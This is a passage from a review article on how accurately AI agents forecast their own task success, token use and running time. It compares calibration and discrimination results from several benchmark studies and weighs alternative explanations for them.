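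The study tested three models: GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model; Qwen3.5-9B, which is small enough to run on a consumer device; and Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained further on terminal tasks. Each model estimated its chance of success at each task from the description alone, then attempted the task 32 times, starting afresh each time. With 32 attempts, the measured success rates depend much less on luck than the result of a single attempt would.

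The tasks came from TBLite, a set of 100, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a harder set of 89. The mean estimate in the table below is approximate because it is the sum of the success rate and the overconfidence.

| Model | Benchmark | Success rate | Overconfidence (points) | Mean estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | TBLite | 73% | 13 | 86% |
| Tmax-9B | TBLite | 55% | 22 | 77% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | TBLite | 42% | 38 | 80% |
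| GLM-5.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 62% | 15 | 77% |
| Tmax-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 32% | 24 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 22% | 41 | 63% |

On TBLite, the mean estimates differ by only 9 points, while the success rates differ by 31. GLM-5.2 was less overconfident than Qwen3.5-9B because it solved more tasks, not because it gave lower estimates. Tmax-9B solved more tasks than Qwen3.5-9B and also gave lower estimates, so its extra training may have improved its forecasts as well as its skill.

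All three models lowered their estimates on the harder benchmark enough to match most, but not all, of the drop in their success rates. Qwen3.5-9B's success rate fell by about 20 points and its mean estimate by about 17. GLM-5.2's success rate fell by about 10 points and its mean estimate by about 8. These models could evidently distinguish the harder set from the easier one using the descriptions. In the experiments by Kaddour and colleagues, by contrast, Gemini 3 Pro gave nearly every task the same estimate before starting.

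A model can recognise that a set of tasks is hard without knowing its own limits. On a task involving a web service with token authentication, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts, or 81%, and Qwen3.5-9B never solved it. On another task, registering a machine-learning model, the forecasts did reflect the difference in ability. GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times, while Qwen3.5-9B predicted 18% and succeeded once. The researchers chose these two examples to illustrate the gap between the models, so they don't show how often either pattern occurs.

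The Brier scores suggest that a model's estimates were of little use in telling which tasks it would complete. On TBLite, GLM-5.2 scored 0.21, Tmax-9B about 0.30 and Qwen3.5-9B about 0.40. Forecasting each model's overall success rate for every task would have scored at most 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24 respectively, which is better in all three cases.

One can also ask what score each model would have received if it had repeated its own mean estimate for every task. For GLM-5.2, with a base rate of 0.728 and overconfidence of 0.13, the formula for a constant forecast gives

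0.728 × 0.272 + 0.13² ≈ 0.215

This is nearly the same as GLM-5.2's score for its actual estimates. The same calculation gives about 0.30 for Tmax-9B and 0.39 for Qwen3.5-9B, also close to their actual scores. Varying the estimate from task to task therefore hardly improved accuracy. The estimates may still have ranked the tasks better than chance, because estimates that tend to be higher for tasks the agent completes, but vary too widely, can produce the same result. If so, recalibration would help by shrinking the differences between estimates.

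GLM-5.2 was the only large model in the comparison, and its gap may not be a good guide to the gap in stronger systems. Overconfidence can't exceed the failure rate. The best systems on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard solve 87.4% of the tasks, so they would be less than 13 points overconfident even if they always predicted certain success. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that such a system can tell which tasks it will fail.

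### Do people forecast their own success better?

Barkan and colleagues had no human comparison because paying people to attempt long coding tasks is expensive. They refer instead to *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025), in which people and chatbots played the same games. In three of its studies, players did a short practice round with the correct answers shown, predicted how many items they would get right in the main round, played that round without feedback, and then estimated how many they had got right.

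In the first of these games, players tried to identify 20 sketches. In the second, they answered 22 trivia questions by saying whether a true value was above or below a given number. The third had 30 similar questions about life at an unnamed university, with answers that nobody could look up. The table gives overconfidence before and after play, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean players did better than they estimated.

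| Player | Sketches | Trivia | University questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4, then 2 | −2, then −8 | 8, then 4 |
| ChatGPT | 4, then 18 | 15, then 15 | 21, then 22 |
| Gemini | 46, then 67 | 22, then 30 | 4, then 12 |
| Claude Sonnet | not tested | −9, then −5 | −1, then 3 |
| Claude Haiku | not tested | 7, then 2 | 13, then 11 |

The researchers used chatbot versions from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with newer versions in some games than in others.

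The result that drew the most attention came from the sketching game, where both people and chatbots were overconfident beforehand and only the people estimated more accurately after playing. Gemini 1.5 Flash predicted that it would identify 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had identified 14. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a Carnegie Mellon University news article, presented this contrast between people and chatbots as the finding of the whole study.

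The other games don't support such a general contrast. People forecast their trivia scores well on average, but after playing they estimated fewer correct answers than guessing would produce. Both Claude models' estimates became more accurate after the trivia game, and Haiku's also improved slightly on the university questions. Cash and colleagues found a clear improvement in people's individual accuracy only in the sketching game, and weaker evidence of improvement on the university questions.

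These games are weak evidence of how an agent will forecast a long task. Each answer was a single output, and the players couldn't run a test, find a mistake and try again. The sketches also tested how well chatbots interpret images, then a fairly new ability. In the trivia games, random guessing gave half marks, so the range of possible success rates was much narrower than in programming.

The advance forecasts were also totals for a whole round. A player who predicts 13 correct answers out of 20 hasn't said which 13, so the forecast can't show whether the player can tell easy items from hard ones. Cash and colleagues calculated AUROCs from confidence ratings that players gave after each guess. Barkan and colleagues describe these AUROCs as comparable to those in their own coding experiments, but ratings given after a guess are a poor human baseline for estimates given in advance.

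The games show that some models are not overconfident and that some learn from their own performance. Claude Sonnet was slightly underconfident beforehand in both games it played, whereas GPT-4o was 15 to 21 points overconfident in the same games. The gap between people and models also depended on the task. It is not known whether experienced programmers would predict their own success at a repository repair better than agents predict theirs.

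### Forecasting tokens and minutes

A forecast of success doesn't cover the cost of the attempt, which depends largely on how many tokens the agent uses. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (April 2026), Bai, Huang and colleagues asked agents on eight models to predict their own token use on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from GitHub. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

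The agents could inspect the repository and run preliminary commands before giving an estimate, but had instructions not to attempt a fix. These forecasts therefore came before work on the solution, but not strictly before the first action. They were based on more information than the forecasts for terminal tasks.

All eight models underestimated their token use. The highest correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, for the tokens Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote. For most models, the tokens they read were harder to predict than the tokens they wrote, and the underestimates were larger. The models still underestimated their use when the researchers removed a worked example from the prompt, so the example alone didn't cause the low estimates.

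Some of the error was unavoidable. Across four runs of the same task, the highest token count was typically about twice the lowest, so no single forecast could have matched them all. This variation explains the scatter around the forecast, but not why the forecasts were consistently too low.

With Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, exploring a task to predict success cost more than twice as much as doing it, so a user who wants a forecast to avoid an expensive attempt would gain nothing from these models. The prediction cost about a third as much as the task with Sonnet 4.5, and less than 6% as much with GPT-5.2.

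Agents made the opposite error when forecasting their running time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, October 2026) asked three newer agents how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks, which ranged from science questions to software projects and automated research. The agents were GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, both running in OpenAI's Codex, and Fable 5.1, running in Anthropic's Claude Code. In separate runs, they did the same tasks with no time limit.

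| Agent | Forecasts that were too long | Median forecast | Median running time | Average overestimate | Typical miss in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 min | 6 min | 3 times | 3.8 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 min | 10 min | 1.4 times | 2.9 times |
| Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 min | 13 min | 1.3 times | 2.6 times |

The averages are geometric, so if a task takes about 9.5 minutes, forecasts of 30 minutes and 3 minutes count as equally wrong. People usually make the opposite mistake and underestimate how long their own tasks will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy.

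The three agents could tell long tasks from short ones. When one task took ten times as long as another, Sol and Fable on average gave forecasts about eight times as long, and Astra about thirteen times. Sol's main problem is that it consistently overestimates, and dividing its forecasts by three would remove much of that bias. A similar correction would do little for Fable, because its forecasts are sometimes much too long and sometimes much too short, and its average bias is small compared with its typical error.

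Predicting a running time is also a different skill from controlling it. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents how long to work, Astra finished 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time, and its typical error was only a factor of 1.18. Astra could check a clock while it worked, and in some runs it appeared to finish early and then waited, but neither helps with a forecast made before starting.

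### Why the two errors point in opposite directions

An agent can use more tokens than it expects and still finish sooner than it expects, because the two quantities grow differently. At each round, an agent on a typical coding system reads the whole history of the attempt again. Suppose each round adds 2,000 tokens of new text. After n rounds, the number of tokens the agent has read is

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 1,000 × n(n + 1)

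Thirty rounds produce 60,000 tokens of new text, but the agent reads 930,000 tokens in total because it rereads the earlier text each round. A forecast based only on the length of the files and the patch will therefore be far too low. Even a forecast that accounts for rereading will be 420,000 tokens, less than half the true number, if it assumes 20 rounds instead of 30.

Rereading earlier text adds much less to the running time. Providers store and reuse the results of processing that text, which is why they charge less for it. Running time probably depends more on how much new text the model writes and how long its commands take to run. In a detailed analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Bai and colleagues found that this stored text made up most of the tokens, so the quantity that agents underestimate most should have relatively little effect on time.

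This explains how agents can avoid underestimating time, but not why they overestimate it. They may have learned how long tasks take from people. Most written accounts of how long it takes to fix a bug describe a human programmer, who reads and types much more slowly than a model. Agents make some allowance for this, but it may be too small. In a preliminary study, Fable 5 predicted that a skilled professional would need about four times as long as it would, and Sol predicted about three times.

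Agents also have little direct information about elapsed time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long a finished run had taken, first with the full session available and then with timestamps and other time clues removed. Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to 5.4. Most of that increase came from short science questions, and without those questions the factor was 1.7. Even so, agents seem to infer durations largely from clock readings in the transcript, which are not available before the first action.

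No one has tested these explanations by asking the same agents for both forecasts in these two studies. The token forecasts came from older models working on a single benchmark, with a chance to inspect the code. The time forecasts came from newer models on 18 benchmarks, and running times also depend on how fast a provider serves the model. A direct test would ask one agent to predict its rounds, tokens and minutes before the same attempt. If it predicted the rounds correctly and still got the tokens wrong, the rereading would be the likely cause. (BAGEN, a study of budgets for agents, asks for remaining needs during the work instead.)

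A token budget based on the agent's own forecast will tend to stop attempts that could have succeeded, and a time limit set the same way will often be looser than necessary.

### Optimism about other events

Agents might overestimate their success because language models are optimistic about outcomes in general. In July 2026, Cho and Koshiyama's *OptimismBench* reported this tendency in 14 of the 16 models it tested and classed the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, as pessimistic.

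Their benchmark concerns events in general, not the model's own success. It describes 60 situations, such as a person taking an exam, and asks separately for the probability of a good outcome and of the corresponding bad one. The situations are invented, so there are no results with which to compare the answers. The benchmark tests whether each pair of answers is consistent, using a score called skew:

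skew = P(good outcome) − (100 − P(bad outcome))

Both probabilities are percentages, and consistent answers give a skew of zero. The average skew was +10.0 for GPT-5.4, −5.1 for Opus 4.6 and −7.7 for Sonnet 4.6. When a scenario explicitly included the relevant probability, every model repeated it and the skew disappeared.

Skew probably does not measure optimism, because it equals the sum of the two percentages minus 100 and so stays the same when the answers for success and failure are swapped. A model that answers 70% for success and 50% for failure has a skew of +20, and so does one that answers 50% for success and 70% for failure. A model that always answers 90% for success and 10% for failure is very optimistic but has a skew of zero. A positive skew means that the two probabilities add up to more than 100%, which could be because the model favours whichever outcome it is asked about.

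That tendency would still matter for agents, because researchers in nearly every experiment in this section asked for the chance of success. A model that inflates the probability of any named outcome would look overconfident when asked that question, and might look underconfident when asked for its chance of failure. Cho and Koshiyama didn't ask models about their own tasks, so their results can't show whether this happens. Researchers could test for it by asking both questions before the same attempt. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time. If it gives itself a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of failure, it overestimates its chances. If it answers 70% to both questions, much of its apparent overconfidence comes from the wording.

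## Forecasts made during the work and after it

Once an agent has begun a task, its transcript contains evidence that the task description didn't. A forecaster that uses this evidence well should raise its estimates for attempts that will succeed and lower them for those that will fail, while the average stays the same. If an agent solves 30% of its tasks, the estimates should average 30% before the work, halfway through and at the end. A steady rise or fall in average confidence therefore means that the estimates were wrong at some stage.

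### One model asked at five points

In February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues published forecasts of success made at five points in each attempt at a task. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems that require changing an average of 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted all 100. A separate copy of the same model made the forecasts, without being able to run the code or see test results.

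| Model | Success rate | Before | 25% done | 50% done | 75% done | Finished patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Each model's average forecast for its finished patches was more than twice their actual success rate. Claude's average forecast fell from 64% before the work to 17% at the three-quarter point, then rose to 61% for the finished patches. Only 27% of the attempts succeeded, so Claude was too pessimistic late in the work and far too optimistic just after it. The model making the mid-task forecast saw the transcript, including errors and detours, and was prompted to consider signs of confusion. The model reviewing the finished patch saw only the patch and the changed code. These differences may explain much of the rise from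 17% to 61%.

Kaddour and colleagues call the decline in confidence during the work "cold feet". Confidence fell in 71% of GPT's attempts and 97% of Claude's. GPT's estimates started far too high, and the decline reduced its overconfidence to 12 points but didn't help distinguish failures from successes. The average estimates for successful and failed attempts stayed within 5 points of each other throughout. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on attempts that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points).

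The AUROCs are low at every stage:

| Model | Before | 25% done | 50% done | 75% done | Finished patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

All three models ranked the tasks slightly better before the work than when they reviewed the result, but the evidence for a real difference is weak. GPT's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it, and Claude's two intervals also overlap. If the rankings were equally good at both times, three independent models would still all differ in the same direction one time in four, and these three were not fully independent because they worked on the same tasks. Gemini's rise to 0.64 mid-task is also weak evidence, because it is based on only 22 successes.

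The difference, if real, is surprising, because the reviewer could see everything the advance forecaster saw, plus the patch. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the task's difficulty. One task asked for a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. The advance forecaster put the chance of success at 45%, because the agent would have to know the exact name of a Chromium option without being able to look it up. The reviewer found the logic of the finished patch sound and gave it 82%, but the patch failed.

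A bias towards their own work is a less likely cause, because both models rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's. On 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches a 74% chance of success on average and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. GPT did solve more of the full set of tasks.

### Asking for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also tried telling the reviewer to find edge cases, failure modes and gaps before estimating the chance of success, instead of asking it whether the patch was correct. In one task, a patch that turned out to fail added a new book identifier to the list of fields that the Open Library website fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave this small, tidy change an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that a later function would still drop the field from the output, and gave it 25%.

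Across the 100 tasks, the share of failed attempts that received an estimate of at least 70% fell from 72% with the ordinary prompt to 45% with the bug-finding prompt. But a prompt could produce this drop by making the reviewer lower all its estimates. When most patches fail, subtracting ten points from every estimate improves calibration without better identifying which ones fail. To test whether the bug-finding prompt helped the reviewer identify broken patches or only lowered its estimates overall, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell for working patches and for broken ones.

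| Model | Drop on working patches | Drop on broken patches | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 to 0.55 | 0.42 to 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 to 0.57 | 0.66 to 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 to 0.64 | 0.37 to 0.24 |

For GPT the two drops are nearly equal, so the prompt only lowered the estimates. Platt scaling, described earlier, adjusts them better, with an ECE of 0.01 against 0.30. Kaddour and colleagues don't mention testing the curve on separate tasks, so 0.01 may be too low, but the gap is large. For Gemini and Claude the drop was larger on broken patches, which suggests that the search for bugs found some real ones, but neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09).

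The bug-finding reviews cost $0.52 each, versus $0.23 for ordinary ones, but their forecasts were still poor. Their Brier scores were 0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude. Using each model's overall success rate as the forecast for every patch would have given better scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20.

Combining the advance estimate with the ordinary review by taking the lower of the two cut GPT's ECE from 0.42 to 0.32, as would any method that lowers inflated forecasts. Taking the higher of the two gave the best ranking, with an AUROC of 0.68 for GPT, but made calibration worse. AUROC is probably the better basis for choosing a combination if the forecasts can be recalibrated afterwards, though with only 100 tasks the difference in AUROC could easily be due to chance.

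### Finished work on other kinds of task

Reviewing code without running it may be a hard case. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their own confidence after completing a task, so the estimates came from the agent that did the work instead of a separate reviewer. Their study first appeared in February 2026 and now covers models as recent as GPT-5.5. The tasks were 165 research and web-browsing questions from GAIA and 26 customer-service requests from τ-bench, in which the agent talks to a simulated airline customer and changes bookings or issues refunds.

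Claude models were especially well calibrated on both benchmarks. They included Opus 4.5, which overrated its finished patches by 34 points on SWE-bench Pro. Both the kind of task and the position of the forecaster differed between these two results, so it isn't clear which matters more. Harder tasks also leave more room for overconfidence. Within GAIA, calibration and discrimination were both modestly worse at the harder levels, though the pattern varied considerably between models.

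Discrimination has stagnated on GAIA but has generally improved in recent models on τ-bench. The τ-bench trend is less certain because it comes from only 26 tasks, but it is a reason not to assume the stagnation extends beyond GAIA.

Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24. If an agent solves a task and reports high confidence, but a wrong answer key marks the task as failed, the agent looks overconfident. Removing the faulty tasks improved predictability for almost all agents, and calibration improved most clearly.

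Faulty tests could make agents look more overconfident than they are on programming benchmarks in the same way, but they are unlikely to explain the results on SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.2-Codex failed 65 of the 100 tasks and overestimated its success rate by 39 percentage points. For faulty tests to account for the whole gap, 39 of those 65 failed patches, or 60%, would have to be correct.

### Does confidence rise or fall during the work?

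Barkan and colleagues followed ten agents through 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Five used OpenAI models and five used Claude models, with GPT-5.1 counted twice, once with reasoning and once without. An agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. After each call, it was told how many it had used and asked how likely it was to resolve the issue with the calls it had left. After submitting, the agent gave a final estimate. The agents were told that they were being evaluated on their forecasts, not on their success at the tasks.

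Every Claude Sonnet model grew more overconfident on average as it worked, although the researchers had expected forecasts to improve as the agents learned more about each task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

Discrimination rose step by step for the OpenAI models, except for GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning. For the Sonnet models, it rose early and then fell below its starting level. The Sonnet models quickly became confident on tasks they went on to solve, and more slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Suppose that after ten calls an agent gives an 80% chance of success to tasks it will solve and 65% to tasks it will fail, and after forty calls it gives 90% and 88%. Both forecasts have risen, but the gap between them has shrunk from 15 points to 2.

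Several Sonnet models regained some ability to tell their successful attempts from their failed ones when asked to reflect on the submitted work. But only four of the ten agents (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning) were significantly better at ranking their attempts by likelihood of success after submission than after the first tool call.

These results appear to contradict those of Kaddour and colleagues, who saw confidence fall in 97% of Claude's attempts. The experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter:

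| | Barkan and colleagues | Kaddour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | The agent doing the work | A separate copy reading the transcript |
| Claude models | Sonnet models up to 4.5, among others | Opus 4.5 |
| Tasks | 499 from SWE-bench Verified | 100 from SWE-bench Pro |
| Moment | After every tool call | At 25%, 50% and 75% of the attempt |
| Prompt | Reports the calls used and asks for the chance of success | Asks if the approach is sound and if there are signs of confusion |

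It probably matters whether the forecaster is the agent doing the work or a separate reader. The agent has just chosen its next step and has reasons for it, and its earlier estimates remain in the conversation, where they may anchor later ones. A separate reader has no such commitments, but it was also prompted to look for problems, and a longer transcript contains more of them to find. In the bug-finding experiment, a similar change of wording lowered estimates by 5 to 18 points, so the prompt could explain part of Claude's 41-point fall between the first and last checkpoints, though hardly all of it.

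The average also depends on how progress is counted. When an agent submitted its work, Barkan and colleagues kept its last estimate in the average for all later steps. Suppose every agent starts at 60%, falls to 40% halfway through and rises to 80% when it finishes. If half the attempts take 20 calls and half take 40, the average after call 20 is 60%, because half the agents have just finished at 80% and the other half are at 40%. Measured halfway through each attempt, the average is 40%. Counting by calls can therefore hide much of a slump. It wouldn't hide all of it in this example, since the average after call 10 would be about 45%, so something else must contribute.

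The tasks are a less convincing explanation. The success rate on a fixed set of tasks doesn't change during the work, so easier tasks can't justify a rise in average confidence when the model starts out overconfident. SWE-bench Verified is generally easier, but that only justifies higher confidence throughout. Differences between the models could still explain the result, because no Claude model appears in both experiments.

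Neither study varied these factors one at a time. A researcher could settle much of the question by stopping each attempt at the same points and asking the acting agent and a fresh copy of the same model, in the same words, whether the attempt will succeed. For now, claims that agents gain or lose confidence as they work apply only to the setups tested.

### When confidence begins to tell success from failure

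A forecast made during the work is most useful if it separates good attempts from bad ones early enough to save effort. In *Last Step Matters* (August 2026), Li, Yu and colleagues measured how early forecasts could do this on research tasks. Five open-weight models, ranging from Qwen3.5-27B to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6, searched the web to answer questions from three benchmarks. BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart contain questions about facts that are deliberately hard to find, while Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions from many fields. Each model attempted every question eight times and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with every tool call.

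In attempts of at least 11 steps, the average AUROC of stated confidence was about 0.60 halfway through, below 0.70 at 90% of the way through, and 0.85 at the last step. Compared with the average over the first 70% of the attempt, final confidence was 15 points higher in successful attempts and 6 points lower in failed ones. Measures based on the probabilities of the model's words were no better early on, and adding them to stated confidence didn't help.

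An AUROC of 0.85 is much higher than any Kaddour and colleagues found for finished patches. A research agent can often tell whether it has found a page that meets every condition in the question, whereas a patch that looks right may still break a requirement that only the tests reveal. Attempts that end without a satisfactory answer are also easy to recognise as failures.

The final confidence estimates were still badly calibrated. They averaged 65%, down from 77% halfway through, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded. They did, however, rank the attempts well enough to act on. If a user treated every attempt with final confidence below 80% as a failure, 95% of the flagged attempts would be actual failures, and the rule would catch 46% of all failures. With the same threshold halfway through, only 68% of flagged attempts went on to fail, compared with 62% of all attempts.

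The wording of the main prompt weakens the result for the early steps. Li and colleagues asked the agent how likely its current search or page visit was to bring relevant information, not how likely it was to answer the question correctly. An agent can be right to expect a useful page and still fail the task. They also tried two prompts asking for the chance that continuing along the current path would lead to the correct answer, and found the same weak start and late jump with Qwen3.5-122B on the two BrowseComp sets. That chance is closer to a forecast of success, but an agent that expects to change its approach should give a low number even if it expects to succeed in the end.

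### Can switching between search paths explain the late signal?

Li and colleagues argue that early confidence predicts the outcome poorly because agents so often abandon the approach it refers to. In one attempt, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters with a prize-winning student, and soon gave up both searches to look for the two together. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% during these searches, then rose to 95% after the combined search led it to the right man.

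Switches in approach, identified by phrases like "let me try a different approach", appeared in 87% of attempts on BrowseComp, 70% on its Chinese version and 37% on Humanity's Last Exam. Before an attempt's last switch, confidence and correctness were almost unrelated, with correlations below 0.15. Five steps after it, the correlations were between 0.3 and 0.5. For GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp, the correlation rose within each group of easy, medium and hard questions, so a difference in difficulty doesn't explain the rise.

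But an observer can identify the last switch only in hindsight, and the steps after it tend to come near the end of the attempt. By then, a successful agent has probably found a promising answer, whether or not it switched. The correlations are therefore consistent with both the switching account and a simpler one, in which confidence becomes informative once the agent has an answer to assess.

Command-line work tests the account better because an agent changes files and settings as it goes, which makes it harder to drop one approach and start over. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, agents switched approaches in 50% of attempts, and early confidence was more informative, as the account predicts.

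| Model | Research tasks, 50% done | Terminal-Bench 2.0, 50% done | Terminal-Bench 2.0, finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

Humanity's Last Exam fits this pattern less well. Agents switched less often there than on Terminal-Bench, yet their early confidence predicted success only weakly. The comparison is rough because the switching rates cover all attempts and the AUROCs cover only the longer ones. Persistent work doesn't guarantee an early signal either. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, the agents were editing code, but the AUROCs of the mid-task forecasts for GPT-5.2-Codex never exceeded 0.53. This may be because a separate copy of the model made the forecasts, in which case the signal depends on whether the forecaster is the agent doing the task, as well as on the path the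 agent takes.

Other results show that an unfinished attempt can contain signs of failure that the agent's stated confidence doesn't reflect. Li and colleagues had a newer model, GLM-5.1, read GLM-4.7's unfinished BrowseComp attempts and look for patterns such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, GLM-5.1's warnings had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. At the end, GLM-4.7's confidence was the better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.81 for GLM-5.1's warnings. Since GLM-5.1 could predict the outcome moderately well from half the transcript, switching can't have made it unpredictable at that point. Kimi K2.6's own confidence at the halfway point also predicted the outcome better than the other research agents' did, with an AUROC of 0.67.

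*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) describes a failure visible in an agent's actions. An agent running on GPT-5.2 had to find young cats for adoption in Seattle on a website whose location field already contained "Columbus, OH". It typed "Seattle, WA" after the old text without deleting it, searched for the combined string, and kept retyping until the run ended at step 16. In this attempt, the repetition was a sign of trouble, but the probabilities of the agent's words were not, because each action was well formed. Over many attempts, the two kinds of evidence, actions and word probabilities, complemented each other.

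Trained predictors can use such evidence during the work. One of them, FailFast–RestartSmart, stops and restarts attempts that it predicts will fail. According to *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), it saves 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens while wrongly flagging 5% of successful attempts. Its developers trained it partly on pairs of successful and failed attempts at the same task, so that it would learn more than which tasks are hard.

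Task difficulty may explain much of the other early signal. Agents run more failed searches on hard questions, so a monitor that counts failed searches could score well by detecting hard questions. Early confidence on Terminal-Bench could also reflect difficulty, since its tasks vary widely. This may not matter to a user deciding whether to give up on a task, but a user deciding whether to restart it needs comparisons between attempts at the same task, like Hathidara's.

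For research tasks, Li and colleagues recommend waiting until the agent finishes before acting on its confidence. They compared two methods. One makes the agent pause and rethink when its confidence drops below 80% mid-task. The other lets the agent finish, and if its final confidence is below 90%, it starts again and is told that its previous answer was probably wrong. Restarting gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps, with both models tested and on all three benchmarks. Some of that gain may come from having another try. A comparison with restarts chosen at random would show how much the confidence contributes.

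### Underestimating what remains

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) had agents estimate, at each turn of a task, a range for how much more of the budget they would need, or declare the task impossible. The five models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 Instant, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. They worked on Sokoban box-pushing puzzles, questions that needed web-style searches, SWE-bench software problems and a simulated warehouse business. The budget consisted of tokens in the first three settings, and of money, time and storage space in the warehouse.

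The researchers first recorded complete attempts without asking for estimates. They then showed each model its own attempt up to a given turn, as if it were its own conversation so far, and asked for an estimate. The model could see its own history, like the acting agent in Barkan and colleagues' study, but its answers couldn't affect what happened next, as with the outside reader in Kaddour and colleagues' study.

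In all 20 combinations of model and setting, underestimates outnumbered overestimates at every stage of the work. Agents may underestimate tokens partly because they overlook how often they reread earlier text, as the previous section suggested, but that can't be the whole reason. BAGEN counts only the fresh tokens of each turn, and the models also underestimated the warehouse budgets, which don't involve rereading.

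The ranges were often wrong even when the task was going well. Among attempts that succeeded, the true remaining budget fell within the stated range in at most 50% of cases (Gemini in the warehouse) and in none at all for Qwen on the search questions. Nor did the models that solved the most tasks give the best ranges. On the search questions, Opus solved 76% and Sonnet 71%, but Sonnet's ranges contained the true figure 37% of the time and those of Opus only 23%. (The paper attaches the same correlation, 0.35, to three different pairs of measures, so such examples are safer evidence than the coefficient.)

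Seeing more of an attempt didn't reliably help models judge whether it could still succeed. Their judgements were scored by macro-F1, which averages how well a model identifies the possible cases and the impossible ones. Gemini scored 40% on Sokoban for the first turn alone and 62% over all turns, but Qwen's score on SWE-bench was lower over all turns (35%) than for the first turn (48%).

Most models also recognised failure late. In attempts that would fail, they still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after spending 60% of the budget. This figure dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the attempt. On the search questions, three of the models never declared a failing attempt impossible at the right time, though most of those attempts lasted only two to four turns, so they had little opportunity to do so.

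Lin and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if each attempt had stopped at the first "impossible".

| Model | Failed attempts stopped early | Tokens saved on failed attempts | Checkpoints in successful attempts wrongly called impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 124 of 215 | 64% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 123 of 221 | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 101 of 183 | 50% | 3.3% |
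| Qwen3-235B | 140 of 306 | 39% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62 of 169 | 28% | 2.2% |

Savings of this size can occur despite late recognition because a single "impossible" at any turn triggers the rule, and a long attempt gives even a model that usually says "possible" many chances to trigger it. Long attempts also use the most tokens, and the savings came mainly from SWE-bench and the warehouse. The short search tasks left almost nothing to save.

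The rule would have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the value of a success relative to the price of tokens. A user running thousands of cheap attempts might accept it, but one with a single important task probably wouldn't. The calculation also assumes that agents would give the same answers if asked during live work, and replayed attempts can't show whether they would.

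## Signals of success inside the model

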